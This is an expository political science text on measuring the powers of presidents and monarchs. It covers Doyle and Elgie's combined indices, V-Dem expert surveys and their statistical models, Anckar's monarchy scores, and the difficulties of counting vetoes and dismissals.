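Doyle and Elgie first searched ten political science journals up to the end of 2011 and found 49 studies that included a measure of presidential power, 38 of which concerned presidential power in general. They then searched more widely for the scores themselves and found 35 measures. Nineteen were original, and the other 16 applied an existing measure to new countries or gave some countries different scores.

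The measures agree poorly with each other. Across the countries that both cover, Shugart and Carey's scores correlate at -0.19 with an index by Lars Johannsen, so presidents who score higher on one tend, if anything, to score slightly lower on the other. Even Hellman's and Frye's scores, which cover the same region, correlate at only 0.50.

Doyle and Elgie set aside five measures that score practice and two that cover a single country. The remaining 28 cover 116 countries and 181 country periods. A country period is a stretch of time in which no constitutional change alters the score. Argentina, for example, has one period before its 1994 constitutional reform and another after it.

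Since the 28 measures use different scales, each score *x* first has to be normalised:

normalised score = (*x* − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Shugart and Carey gave Panama 17 points on a scale from 0 to 40, which normalises to 17 ÷ 40 = 0.425. Three other measures cover Panama, and the mean of the four normalised scores is 0.474.

Doyle and Elgie then rescale the means so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. According to the online appendix to *Maximizing the Reliability of Cross-National Measures of Presidential Power*, the lowest mean is 0.040, for China, and the highest is 1.000, for the Comoros, Congo-Brazzaville and Djibouti. Panama's final score is therefore (0.474 − 0.040) ÷ (1.000 − 0.040), or 0.45. They call these scores prespow1.

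The last step, stretching the means, makes little difference for Panama, but it changes the meaning of zero. China's final score is 0 because no other country in the set scored lower, even though its president has some powers according to the only measure that covers China. Subtracting a score for practice from a score for law requires a zero that means "no power", so the means before stretching are the better starting point.

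To check whether the scores move in the right direction, Doyle and Elgie look at Argentina, whose prespow1 score rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with the constitutional reform of 1994. The reform wrote emergency decrees and partial vetoes into the constitution for the first time. On a strict reading of the text, this gave the president more legislative powers, so the rise is correct as a measure of law. But the reform also created a chief of cabinet whom Congress could remove, and it restricted the delegation of powers to the president. The opposition leader, Raúl Alfonsín, had agreed to it because he believed it would limit the president. The higher score therefore does not show that Argentine presidents could do more in 1995 than in 1993.

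### Weighting the measures

An average gives every measure the same weight, so a country's score depends heavily on who happened to score it. The Comoros, Congo-Brazzaville and Djibouti each score a perfect 1.000 on the basis of a single measure. To address this, Doyle and Elgie's second set of scores, prespow2, gives more weight to measures that agree with the others, which lowers all three countries' scores to 0.79.

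The weights come from principal component analysis. After putting all the measures on a common footing, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the method combines them into one weighted sum:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*₂₈*X*₂₈

Each *X* is a country's score on one measure, and each *a* is that measure's weight. The method sets the weights so that *Y* captures as much as possible of the variation in all 28 measures. The more closely a measure rises and falls with the others, the larger its weight.

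This calculation needs a complete table, with a score from every measure for every country period. On average, a country period has only 2.7 of the 28 possible scores, so about nine cells in ten are blank. Doyle and Elgie fill the blanks with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with estimates of each measure's average and of how the measures vary together. The expectation step fills each blank with the value those estimates predict, given the scores that country period does have. The maximisation step uses the filled table to improve the estimates. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

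The resulting weighted sum captures 55% of the variation in the 28 measures. Shugart and Carey's scores, the model for most of the others, get a weight of only 0.09, and the sum leaves 87% of their variation unexplained. The three largest weights, all between 0.23 and 0.25, go to measures by Elgie and Sophia Moestrup, by Doreen Spörer and by Elgun Taghiyev, all of which cover post-communist countries. These weights call for slight caution, because a measure may differ from most of the others either because its coders made mistakes or because it covers a different kind of presidency, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

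Doyle and Elgie tested whether prespow2 depends on how they filled the blanks. They used a different technique to produce ten completed tables and a version of the analysis that allows for change over time. The new scores correlated with prespow2 at more than 0.93, which suggests that the choice of algorithm has little effect, though both versions start from the same sparse table.

For some countries the choice between the two sets matters a great deal:

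| Country and period | prespow1 | prespow2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, since 1960 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Russia, since 1994 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Panama, since 1972 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Iceland, since 1944 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| United States, since 1788 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| France, 1963–2008 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Austria, since 1945 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The American president scores about three times as high as the Austrian one on prespow1, but the two are level on prespow2. Iceland moves from well below Russia on prespow1 to above it on prespow2. A high score for Iceland has some basis in the text of its constitution. *President and Assemblies. 25 years after Shugart and Carey's book*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, gives Iceland as a case where the constitution, taken literally, lets the president move against the government alone. But such a score depends on how coders treat countersignature, and no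 weighting of the measures can correct for a rule that the original coders applied differently or not at all.

The weights in prespow2 apply to whole measures, not to individual powers. If a scholar gave a veto and the right to call referendums equal weight, they remain equal within that scholar's total, whatever weight that total has in prespow2.

### What a wide interval warns of

Doyle and Elgie publish a 95% confidence interval beside each score that rests on more than one measure. The interval shows how closely the scholars who scored a country agreed with each other, not how far the score might be from the truth, which is the usual meaning of a confidence interval.

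Cyprus is the extreme case. Only two of the 28 measures cover it. Its president scores 13 out of 40 on one, which is 0.325, and 16 out of 16 on the other, which is 1. The mean is 0.6625. Doyle and Elgie's interval extends on either side of the mean by the standard error multiplied by a value from the *t* distribution. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, and the multiplier is larger when there are fewer scores. For Cyprus the standard error is 0.3375 and the multiplier is 12.706, so the interval runs from -3.63 to 4.95.

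Those limits are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are not a useful range for the president's power. They show that two specialists read the same constitution and reached very different conclusions. Doyle and Elgie note that a high score for Cyprus looks plausible, since it is the only presidential system in Europe, and they let each researcher decide whether to keep the country. For a study of a few countries, it is better to read the constitution and find out which clauses the two scholars interpreted differently.

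A missing interval is easier to overlook and may be worse. Of the 181 country periods, 54 have only one score, so they can have no interval. Botswana's president, for example, has a raw score of 0.75 with no interval, which a reader could mistake for certainty.

A narrow interval can also mislead, because scholars who borrow each other's items, and sometimes each other's readings, can agree closely and all be wrong. Austria's interval runs from 0.100 to 0.156, and Shugart and Carey's score of 5 points out of 40, or 0.125, falls inside it. But that score includes the doubtful 0 for dismissing the cabinet.

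Doyle and Elgie also use the standard errors to suggest prespow1 for work on Latin America alone, and prespow2 for Africa or for all regions together. Prespow2 has a wider spread of standard errors than prespow1 in Latin America, a narrower one in Africa and Asia, and almost the same spread in Europe. A cautious statistician might not give this comparison much weight, because the raw prespow2 scores span a range about a fifth narrower than the raw prespow1 scores, which partly explains their smaller standard errors.

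### Choices hidden in the items

Statistical methods cannot determine what belongs in an index. In *Beyond the "Considerable Powers" Debate*, Köker argues that scholars build their theories of power into their methods without saying so. He compares several indices and finds that scholars partly agree on the core sources of presidential power but still differ considerably. They differ most clearly on popular election, which some treat as a power in its own right and some use to weight the other powers, while others score only popularly elected presidents.

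Suppose two presidents have identical legal powers, but voters elect one and parliament elects the other. If popular election is an item in the index, the first president gets an extra point or so. If it is a weight, the advantage grows with the number of powers, and a popularly elected figurehead gains almost nothing. If the index covers only popularly elected presidents, it excludes the second president and every monarch. For comparing law with practice, it seems best to leave popular election out of the de jure score, because a popular mandate does not entitle a president to do anything in particular. The mandate may help to explain why one president gets away with more than another, but it can't be used as a separate explanation if the score already includes it.

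The powers an index omits also matter. None of Shugart and Carey's ten items concerns foreign policy. *Reassessing Duvergerian semi-presidentialism* uses voter turnout to measure presidential power, on the assumption that more people will vote for a president than for a parliament if the president is the one with power. Across 28 parliamentary democracies with popularly elected presidents, the presidents who counted as strong by this test were those with a central role in foreign policy. Turnout is an indirect sign of power, since voters may respond to a president's fame or to a close race. Still, the result suggests that the ten-item index may leave out the power voters care about most.

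Prespow1 barely distinguishes between weak presidents. Those of Germany, Greece, India, Ireland and Israel all score between 0 and 0.07. In *The Measurement of Presidential Strength*, Fruhstorfer argues that the established tools soon become inadequate when they also have to cover parliamentary systems, and offers an index designed to capture minor constitutional powers, with scores for 46 countries over 70 years.

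Instead of weighting all items equally, an index can use weights based on a survey of experts. For *Measuring legislative power*, Chernykh, Doyle and Power surveyed 296 political scientists in 2014 about the 32 items in an existing index of parliamentary powers, used the answers to give each item its own weight, and recalculated the scores of 158 legislatures. The same method would work for heads of state. It would replace the assumption that a veto and a referendum count equally with a published judgement that others could dispute. It would not help with powers whose value depends on other powers, because a weighted sum still scores each power independently of the others.

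### Keeping the dimensions apart

Another response is to sort presidents into types instead of giving each a single score. Åberg and Denk (2023), in *The dimensionality of presidential powers*, start from the relations between the president, the prime minister and parliament. They identify the institutional dimensions along which presidents' powers vary and use them to propose a typology. Presidents A and B would presumably fall into different types, as they should. But a typology gives no simple ranking, and a researcher with a few dozen countries may have only two or three in each type.

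Scores can also be combined without adding them. *Introducing the comparative semi-presidential database (CSPD)* (Åberg and Denk, 2024) requires a country to meet all four of its conditions to count as semi-presidential, so extra strength on one cannot make up for the lack of another. The conditions are as follows: the country is a democracy, it has a popularly elected president with a fixed term, that president can appoint the prime minister or the cabinet, and the cabinet answers to a parliament that can dismiss it.

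An "and" rule avoids the problem of substitution, but a single requirement can change the result. Austria fails the test for 2016 because its voters can remove the president by referendum, so the database does not treat the term as fixed, though this has little to do with how much the president can do. Dropping the requirement of democracy raises the number of semi-presidential cases, each one country in one year, from 881 to 2,325. "And" rules are good for sorting countries into kinds, but they discard too much information to measure the strength of an office, which varies by degree.

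### Which score to use

Researchers testing a theory about one power should use the score for that power rather than an index. To explain budget balances, José Antonio Cheibub used only the president's budget and veto powers, a choice Doyle and Elgie cite with approval. A general index would also have included the powers to call referendums and dissolve the assembly, which have no obvious bearing on deficits. An index makes sense when the theory is about the overall strength of the office, for example whether a powerful presidency reduces the number of parties.

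In either case the researcher should run the analysis again with a second measure. For a single power, this might be a yes-or-no veto score instead of a graded one, or another scholar's reading of the same clauses. For general power, it means another index. *Codebook* (Hicken and Stoll 2013), the guide to the data behind a study of presidential elections, lists several versions of the variable for presidential powers. Hicken and Stoll use one in the main models and the others to check the results.

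Repeating an analysis with alternative indices is one of the easiest precautions in this field, and the evidence suggests that it matters. Doyle, in *The Presidential 'Toolkit'*, did this with a published study and found that results can be highly sensitive to the index chosen. One replication does not show how many findings would change. But Doyle and Elgie counted 45 studies that used presidential power to explain something else, and 30 of them reported a significant effect. Most had borrowed another scholar's scores, and correlations between indices are as low as -0.19, so some of those effects are probably due to the choice of index.

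This difficulty affects Shugart and Carey's best-known claim, that democracies with weak presidents last longer. *Revisiting Shugart and Carey's Relation of Executive Powers and Democratic Breakdown* retested the claim with later history and a measure that looks at combinations of powers instead of sums, and found little support for it. Since both the measure and the period changed, the new measure may not entirely explain the different result. Shugart and Carey wrote in their preface to the special issue that their book was "rough and imprecise in places".

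Labels need the same check as scores. Åberg and Denk's classification shares only about a third of its semi-presidential cases with each rival database. Even when they applied Elgie's definition, only around 40% of the cases overlapped with Elgie's own database. Differences in sources and years explain part of the mismatch, but the overlap is poor for a definition that is supposed to be easy to apply.

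Comparing total scores can hide the gap between law and practice, even if everyone accepts the index. For example, a president might have a strong veto on paper and no role in choosing ministers, but in practice never dare to veto and still pick half the cabinet. The legal and practical totals could be equal, giving a gap of zero even though law and practice differ on both items. Researchers therefore have to subtract the scores item by item before computing any total.

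## Asking experts what the office could do in practice

Subtracting item by item requires a second set of scores, for what the head of state could do in practice. Alan Siaroff, a Canadian political scientist, published an early set in 2003. He asked nine yes-or-no questions about the presidents of the world's democratic republics and answered them according to actual political practice, so a power that existed only on paper scored nothing. Each yes was worth one point, for a scale from 0 to 9. The questions include whether the president chairs cabinet meetings, plays a central part in forming the government, can veto bills and can dissolve parliament at will. They also cover foreign policy. But presidents also get one point if voters elect them and another if their election coincides with parliament's. Neither is a power, so an elected figurehead scores at least 1.

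Anckar values Siaroff's article for showing how many mixtures of powers the label "semi-presidential" fails to cover. The article is less useful for comparing law with practice because it leaves out monarchs and relies on one scholar's yes-or-no answers, which cannot show how strong a veto is or how much specialists disagree about it.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has since recruited specialists on each country to answer questions on graded scales. The questions apply to monarchs as well as presidents, and for many countries the answers go back to 1789.

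### What V-Dem asks

Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *V-Dem Codebook v15*, set out the questions and the permitted answers. Those for the veto and for dissolution are as follows:

| Answer | Veto: would it succeed? | Dissolution: would it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes, but a simple majority can override it | Yes, but only in response to certain events, such as repeated failure to form a cabinet |
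| 2 | Yes, but a majority of all members can override it | Yes, at the head of state's discretion, with restrictions such as "once a year" |
| 3 | Yes, but only a larger majority, such as two thirds, can override it | Yes, at the head of state's discretion, without restrictions |
| 4 | Yes, and nobody can override it | – |

The answers on dismissing ministers follow the same four steps as those on dissolution. The question on appointing ministers has five answers, which depend on whether the head of state picks the whole cabinet or only its leader, and on whether the legislature has to consent. The question on proposing laws has three: the head of state can propose them in all areas and has the exclusive right to do so in some, shares the right with the legislature, or cannot propose them. On domestic policy, experts tick the bodies, such as the ruling party, the military, a royal council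 or a foreign power, whose approval the head of state customarily needs before making an important decision.

The wording of these questions matters more than the scales. For the veto, dissolution and dismissal, V-Dem asks whether the head of state would be likely to succeed if he or she tried. It tells experts to answer "regardless of whether this is regulated by law" and regardless of whether anyone has used the power. The questions thus apply Morriss's idea of power as a capacity. An expert on Denmark can answer that a royal veto would fail, although section 22 of the constitution seems to allow one. An expert on Australia can answer that the governor-general could dismiss ministers in 1974, a year before Kerr did so.

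The answer options for the veto question partly reflect the law, however, because they describe the rule for overriding a veto. If overriding a veto takes two thirds of parliament and the president's opponents hold three quarters of the seats, every veto would fail, so an expert might answer 0. Another expert might answer 3, because that option describes the two-thirds rule. The codebook does not specify which answer is correct.

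The instructions on ministers are clearer. Experts should ignore the political repercussions of a dismissal, such as a vote of no confidence. If appointments require the legislature's consent, experts should say so even when the president controls the majority and consent is a formality. Both instructions lead experts to rate the lasting strength of the office rather than the current party balance. The scores therefore lie between what Morriss called "ableness" and "ability".

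V-Dem's scale also has different steps from Shugart and Carey's. The American veto, which Congress can override by a two-thirds vote, gets 2 out of 4 on Shugart and Carey's scale and would get 3 out of 4 on V-Dem's. Subtracting the V-Dem score (0.75) from the Shugart and Carey score (0.50) gives a gap of -0.25, although law and practice agree. To avoid this false gap, a researcher has to score the constitution again using V-Dem's answer options.

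### From five opinions to one score

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each country and question. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), about 85% of the experts are academics, and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they score. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because taking part could be dangerous in a repressive country. Experts answer each question for a series of years and rate their confidence from 1 to 100.

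A plain average of the answers would be misleading, because experts use the same scale differently. If a president consults party leaders before dismissing a minister, one expert may call this a restriction and another may not. V-Dem therefore combines the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychology and educational testing. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The model assumes that the power has a true level on a continuous scale, which each expert perceives with some error.
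2. Each expert has personal thresholds, the levels at which he or she moves from one answer to the next. The model estimates them from patterns in the answers, on the assumption that experts do not differ too wildly.
3. The model estimates how reliable each expert is, and reliable experts count for more.
4. The calculation starts from the average of the country's raw answers, weighted by the experts' confidence, and then adjusts it for thresholds and reliability.
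5. The result is a best estimate for each country and year, with a range of uncertainty that widens when experts disagree or when few of them answered.

In symbols, the probability that an expert chooses answer *k* or a lower one is

P(answer ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *βz*)

Here *z* is the true level of the power, *τ*ₖ is the threshold above which this expert moves on from answer *k*, and *β* is the expert's reliability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose *z* is 0.5 and two experts both have a *β* of 1. If the first expert's threshold for the top answer is 0.3, the probability of that answer is 1 − Φ(0.3 − 0.5), or 58%. If the second expert's threshold is 0.9, the probability is 34%. The two will often disagree about the same president, and the model can attribute much of the difference to their thresholds.

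To estimate thresholds across countries, V-Dem needs experts who have judged the same cases. About 12% of its experts score more than one country, usually two or three. Many also rate vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that require no knowledge of any country. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that too few experts score several countries to make the scores fully comparable, so they treat a run of years in which no expert changed an answer as a single year. This gives more weight to experts who know several countries.

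All this suits the veto less well than a question such as how violent an election was, where one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". Suppose half the experts on a monarchy answer 0, because the monarch would never get away with refusing a law, and half answer 4, because the constitution has no procedure for overriding a refusal. An estimate near the middle would describe a veto that a majority of all members can override, which none of the experts believes exists. The range of uncertainty should be wide, but it would not show why the experts disagree. A researcher can look for the reason in their individual answers, which V-Dem publishes without names for 273 questions, according to *Download the data* (2026).

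The model also cannot correct an error that all the experts share. If they all assume that a head of state who signs a decision also made it, their ratings will look reliable because they agree.

### Anckar's index and what it says about monarchs

Anckar's index adds up the answers to seven V-Dem questions for democracies from 1850 to 2019. Some questions are yes-or-no and others are graded, and Anckar rescales the graded answers to run from 0 to 1.

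Three of the index's seven questions concern appointing and dismissing ministers, so control of the cabinet makes up three sevenths of the total. Sums of constitutional scores have the same weakness, so it is better to compare each answer separately with a constitution.

Anckar writes that in many democratic monarchies the prime minister holds all the political power. An earlier article by Anckar, *Constitutional monarchies and semi-constitutional monarchies*, covers the exceptions in more detail, using nine V-Dem questions instead of seven for the years 1800 to 2017. It finds 20 countries that were democracies with a resident monarch at some time in that period. In 17 of them, the monarch held at least some power over ministers, laws, domestic policy or dissolution while the country was democratic. Monarchs in Bhutan, Greece, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Thailand have had power in all four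 areas.

Most of these monarchs held powers that dated from before democracy, and few kept them for long. Sweden's king and prime minister shared executive power for a few years after 1911, until the 1917 election forced the king to accept a government with a parliamentary majority. Spain's king had considerable power in 1977 and lost it under the 1978 constitution. In Yugoslavia, by contrast, King Alexander I gradually gained power, abolished the constitution in 1929 and ended democracy. Strong monarchs have lasted in democracies mainly in very small states, perhaps because people there feel closer to the ruler and see the monarchy as part of the country's identity.

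The broad pattern is believable, but some of the evidence for it does not come from V-Dem's experts. V-Dem did not cover Liechtenstein, Monaco or Tonga, so Anckar scored them from other sources. The scores for two of the five monarchies with power in all four areas therefore depend on one scholar's reading of those sources.

When V-Dem's experts did answer, they sometimes seem to have counted ceremonial powers as actual ones. They credited many monarchs with the power to appoint the prime minister although these monarchs only sign the appointment, so Anckar's article drops the question from the later analysis. The wording probably contributed, because V-Dem asks whether the head of state can appoint ministers or whether his or her approval is *necessary* for the appointment, and a signature is literally necessary. The 2022 index also includes the appointment of ministers. If an expert answers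 that a monarch appoints only the prime minister, with parliament's consent, that answer is step 1 of 4 and could add a quarter of a point to a figurehead's score.

Luxembourg is puzzling for the same reason. Its Grand Duke has power in three of the four areas according to the V-Dem data, and the article counts the country among the three long-lasting democracies with a powerful monarch. Yet it also describes the Grand Duke as having much less power in practice than under the constitution. The experts may have relied too heavily on the constitution's text. Belgium's king appears as influential in the executive only in 1959. Anckar guesses that the experts were thinking of King Baudouin's role in the independence of the Belgian Congo. Such influence is real, but it shows little about what a Belgian king could do in an ordinary year.

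V-Dem also measures the *relative* power of the two offices by comparing the head of state's control over appointing and dismissing ministers with the head of government's. Coppedge and colleagues use the comparison to decide which office counts as the chief executive. This helps in semi-presidential systems, where the label does not show who is in charge. Relative power would be a poor measure of a president's de facto power, though, because it can rise when the prime minister loses control over ministers to parliament, even if the president gains nothing.

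### Traps in the data

V-Dem asks experts about the person who effectively acts as head of state, who is not always the official one. In some communist countries the official head of state was a functionary and the party chairman represented the country in practice, so experts score the chairman. Subtracting those scores from the constitutional ones would compare the official head of state's legal powers with the chairman's actual powers, which could make a weak office look powerful. The same problem arises when a regent acts for a child monarch, or when someone stands in for a president who is too ill to work. The dataset includes each head of state's name and title, so researchers can check whether the person scored holds the office described in the constitution.

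In countries such as Australia and Canada, V-Dem's experts score the governor-general instead of the British monarch. The Australian scores for 1975 therefore describe Kerr's power, not the Queen's. Anckar leaves these countries out of the article on monarchs because local politicians usually choose the governor-general, whose position resembles a ceremonial president's.

The question on proposing laws is scored in the opposite direction from the other graded powers, with 0 for the greatest power and 2 for none. Subtracting each answer from 2 reverses the scale. Without this correction, a figurehead gains a full point out of seven, and a president who alone can propose laws in some areas loses a point.

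The question on domestic policy is harder to fix. Coppedge and colleagues tell experts to tick "none" both if the head of state needs nobody's approval and if the head of state has no power to make important decisions, so an absolute ruler and a figurehead can get the same answer. Researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the answers to the questions on ministers and laws.

Some scores come from very few experts. Version 16 averages 5.1 experts per country and survey, but only one or two per country before 1900. Those historical experts also scored about twenty later years, usually 1900 to 1920, so that V-Dem could compare them with its modern experts. This helps to align the two periods, but Anckar's scores for the second half of the nineteenth century still depend on the judgment of one or two experts per country. The dataset shows the number of experts behind each score,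 and a cautious researcher would repeat the analysis without the scores based on the fewest experts.

Yearly scores can also mislead when powers change during the year, because the dataset averages scores by the number of days they applied. If a constitutional reform ends an absolute veto halfway through the year, that year's score will fall about halfway between the old level and the new one, a level of power the head of state never held. V-Dem offers a version with exact dates that avoids this problem. V-Dem also leaves out executives who served for less than 100 days, so it is of little use for studying very short presidencies.

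V-Dem released version 16 in March 2026, with data for 2025 on 182 countries. It still runs the survey on the executive, which contains the head-of-state questions, and has resumed its separate survey on regimes after a year without an update. The questions described above come from version 15, so users of version 16 should check them against the codebook in the download. Studies should name the version they used, because estimates for past years may change between releases as V-Dem adds new experts and vignettes to the model.

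### The risk of circular reasoning

Elgie makes the main objection to scoring practice in *Three waves of semi-presidential studies*, where he criticises the use of Duverger's definition. Scholars often called a country semi-presidential only if they had seen its president exercise considerable power. They then found that powerful presidents clashed with their prime ministers, and concluded that semi-presidentialism causes tension. This conclusion was bound to follow, because they had chosen the countries by how their presidents behaved.

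Elgie's objection was about classifying countries, but it also applies to expert scores. An expert who remembers a president forcing out three governments will probably rate that president's power over ministers highly. If a researcher then uses the rating to explain why those governments fell, the reasoning is circular, because the rating was partly based on their fall.

Party politics causes a similar problem. Elgie's *Types of Head of State in European Politics* attributes differences in presidential power to a mix of constitutional powers, party politics and norms of behaviour. A score for power in practice may reflect all three. Suppose experts on France lowered their ratings of Mitterrand after the right won parliament in March 1986. If a study used those ratings to show that presidents lose power when they lose their majority, its result would partly reflect the experts' own assumptions.

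V-Dem reduces this risk by instructing experts to disregard votes of no confidence and to record parliamentary consent even when it is a formality. But the answers about monarchs who sign appointments suggest that experts do not always apply the questions strictly. The usual remedy, using earlier scores to explain later events, is also of limited help because V-Dem collected its first ratings, for 1900 to 2012, in 2012 and 2013. An expert rating the Australian governor-general for 1974 would have known about the dismissal of 1975. Hindsight may make that score more accurate, but it also makes the score useless for predicting the dismissal. Ratings from the yearly updates since then are less exposed to this problem.

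Anckar replies that constitutions are often a worse guide, above all in monarchies. Norway's constitution still gives the king the power to choose his council, but the monarch has had no influence on the choice since 1928. Elgie concedes much of this for presidents. Iceland's president often scores high on constitutional measures despite being mainly a figurehead, and France's often scores low despite having often been very powerful. In a review titled *Carsten Anckar. 2022. Presidents, Monarchs, and Prime Ministers*, Kolkmann (2023) praises Anckar's book for covering the informal side of politics.

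Anckar also admits that experts' criteria can vary substantially, and that V-Dem has no question on a monarch's control of foreign policy. The case for scoring practice is still convincing when the aim is to describe who holds power, and a comparison that includes monarchs can hardly do without it. Whether the scores can also help explain an outcome depends on the outcome. An expert is unlikely to rate the power of dissolution by looking at budget deficits, so a researcher could use that rating in a study of deficits. Using it to explain early elections would be much riskier, because the expert would have based the rating on them. Anckar's later paper compares constitutional scores with V-Dem's for semi-presidential democracies.

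### Comparing pairs instead of using a scale

A survey can also avoid thresholds. Lowande and Shipan (2021), in *Where Is Presidential Power?*, studied how much discretion American presidents have to decide whether to act and what to do in 54 areas of policy, such as food inspection and prescription drugs. They recruited scholars of politics, law, economics, history and public policy, and showed each one twenty randomly chosen pairs of policy areas. The scholars only had to pick the area in each pair where the president has more discretion.

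There are 1,431 possible pairs of 54 areas, so no expert judges more than a small fraction of them. A statistical model fills in the rest by giving each area a level of discretion, *d*, that best fits all the choices together. In a common model of this kind, the probability that an expert picks area *i* over area *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*dᵢ* − *dⱼ*))

When experts compare two areas with equal discretion, each area wins half the time. An area with one unit more discretion than the other wins about 73% of the time. Experts never have to say what counts as "a lot" of discretion, so it doesn't matter whether they think presidents are strong or weak in general.

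Lowande and Shipan found that presidents have more discretion in foreign than in domestic affairs, as political scientists had long suspected. They also found that presidents act alone more often where they have more discretion. Much of this discretion comes from ordinary laws rather than the constitution. Lowande and Shipan cite an estimate that more than 99% of major American laws delegate some authority to government agencies. This may help explain why the American president scores low on constitutional indices but seems strong to specialists.

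Researchers cannot subtract this method's scores from a constitutional score to measure the gap between formal and actual power, because the scores have no zero that means "no power". The formula uses only differences between areas, so adding 10 to every *d* would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The method would also be difficult to extend to many countries if experts had to compare two countries directly, since only about one in eight of V-Dem's experts scores more than one country.

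Elgie's objection also applies to pairwise comparison. Scholars may believe that presidents have wide discretion over foreign policy because they have seen presidents act alone on it. Lowande and Shipan treat the link between discretion and unilateral action as support for their measure. It probably is, but the experts already knew a good deal about what presidents had done.

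## Testing the scores against what heads of state do

Constitutional scores are safer to test against what heads of state do than expert ratings are, because a coder can score a constitution without knowing how anyone has used it. Political scientists have counted vetoes, appointments and dismissals, and found that heads of state with more power on paper often don't do more of these things. Scores for single powers tend to be more informative than total scores, but what heads of state do also depends heavily on which parties control the parliament and the cabinet.

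### What to count, and what to divide by

Seven kinds of act leave enough of a record to count:

| Act | Where to find it | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Parliament's file on each bill | Bills sent to the head of state |
| Referral of a law to the constitutional court | The court's list of cases | Bills sent to the head of state |
| Refused appointment | News reports, memoirs and interviews | Nominations, or cabinets formed if nominations are secret |
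| Appointment of non-party ministers | Cabinet lists and ministers' biographies | All ministers in the cabinet |
| Dismissal of a government | Dates and reasons for each cabinet's end | Cabinets formed, or months in office |
| Dissolution of parliament | The decree calling the election | Parliamentary terms |
| Refused assent by a monarch | Parliament's records and the official gazette | Bills sent for assent |

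Köker found in *Presidential Activism in Central and Eastern Europe* that presidents vetoed more often when parliament passed more bills, so a raw total of vetoes partly measures how busy parliament was. Two presidents who each veto ten bills are behaving differently if one received 100 bills and the other 1,000. Köker also left out Slovenia, whose president has no legislative powers. Recording zero vetoes for Slovenia would have wrongly suggested that its president could veto bills but chose not to.

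Dismissals are hard to compare because a president has far more time to dismiss a cabinet that lasts three years than one that lasts three months. Researchers usually handle this with survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a cabinet falls at a given moment if it has lasted until then. They report the result as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 for a presidential power means that cabinets under presidents who have that power face twice the risk of falling that other cabinets do, and a ratio of 1 means that the risk is the same.

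Refused appointments are the hardest to find. A prime minister who learns in private that the president will not accept a name can submit another without the refusal becoming public, so the known cases are mostly public deadlocks. *How constitutional and institutional rules affect non-partisan ministerial appointments* (Semenova, Dowding and Kaiser, 2025) describes two from Italy. President Giorgio Napolitano refused to appoint Pier Luigi Bersani, who had a majority in the lower house but not in the Senate. In 2018 President Sergio Mattarella refused a candidate who seemed unlikely to win even a narrow majority.

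Researchers counting these acts also have to establish who made the decision. Italian presidents signed dissolutions in 1972 and 1979 after alternative governments had failed to win a vote of confidence, and on many other occasions they tried to prevent one. A dissolution can therefore mean that the president failed to get what he wanted. In Romania, President Emil Constantinescu dismissed Prime Minister Radu Vasile in 1999 under a vague clause about prime ministers who were "unable to govern". Ten of the 17 cabinet ministers had already resigned, so the dismissal may have changed little.

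Even a seemingly simple count of nonpartisan ministers depends on how they are defined. Vittori, Pilet and colleagues (2023) count ministers who are neither party politicians nor elected, and find that their average share of European cabinets rose from 9.5% to 14.2% between 2000 and 2020. Semenova, Dowding and Kaiser count everyone who had no formal party affiliation when appointed, and put the share at 19% by the start of the 2020s. The two datasets cover slightly different countries, but the looser definition probably explains some of the difference.

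### Why a strong veto may go unused

Parliaments that expect a veto change their bills beforehand, behaviour that the American political scientist Charles Cameron modelled in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). These changes can badly distort a count of vetoes.

Suppose a country spends 20 million a year on railways. Parliament wants to spend 80 million and the president wants 40 million, and each prefers amounts closer to their own target. If the president vetoes a bill, spending stays at 20 million. The president will sign any bill for up to 60 million, because 60 is no further from 40 than 20 is. Parliament therefore passes a bill for 60 million and the president signs it. Spending is 20 million lower than parliament wanted, even though the president did not veto anything.

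Now suppose a simple majority can override the veto. Parliament passes 80 million. If the president vetoes the bill in protest, parliament overrides the veto. The president who could not change the outcome then has more vetoes on record than the president who could.

In this kind of model, effective vetoes happen mainly when parliament misjudges the president. Suppose that on any bill there is a one in ten chance that the president is stricter, wanting 30 million and refusing anything above 40 million. If parliament plays safe and passes 40 million, it misses its target by 40 million. If it gambles on 60 million, it misses by 20 million if the president signs and by 60 million if the president vetoes. Gambling therefore misses by an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 million, which is less than 40 million, so parliament gambles.

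Of 100 such bills, the president vetoes ten and signs 90. If the president had no veto power, parliament would have spent 80 million each time. The ten vetoes save 10 × 60 = 600 million, and the 90 signed bills save 90 × 20 = 1,800 million. Three quarters of the president's effect on spending therefore comes from signed bills.

As the chance of a strict president rises, vetoes at first become more common. Once that chance passes one half, risking a veto is no longer worthwhile for parliament, so it sends 40 million every time. Vetoes therefore fall to zero when the president has the most influence.

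In practice, a president may veto an acceptable bill in the hope of getting a better one, and parliament may send the president a bill in order to provoke a veto that will be unpopular with voters. Both raise the number of vetoes for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the office.

Liechtenstein is an example of the same problem in a monarchy. The prince can refuse assent to a law even after voters have approved it in a referendum. In August 2011, a month before a vote on legalising abortion in the first twelve weeks, Hereditary Prince Alois, who acts as head of state for his father, announced that he would refuse. Voters rejected the proposal by about 52% to 48%, so Alois did not have to carry out the threat and the count of refused assents stayed at zero. The result was close enough that the threat could have decided it, but nobody can be sure, because some voters opposed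 abortion anyway and others may have voted yes out of annoyance. In 2012 about three quarters of voters rejected a proposal to end the prince's veto over referendum results.

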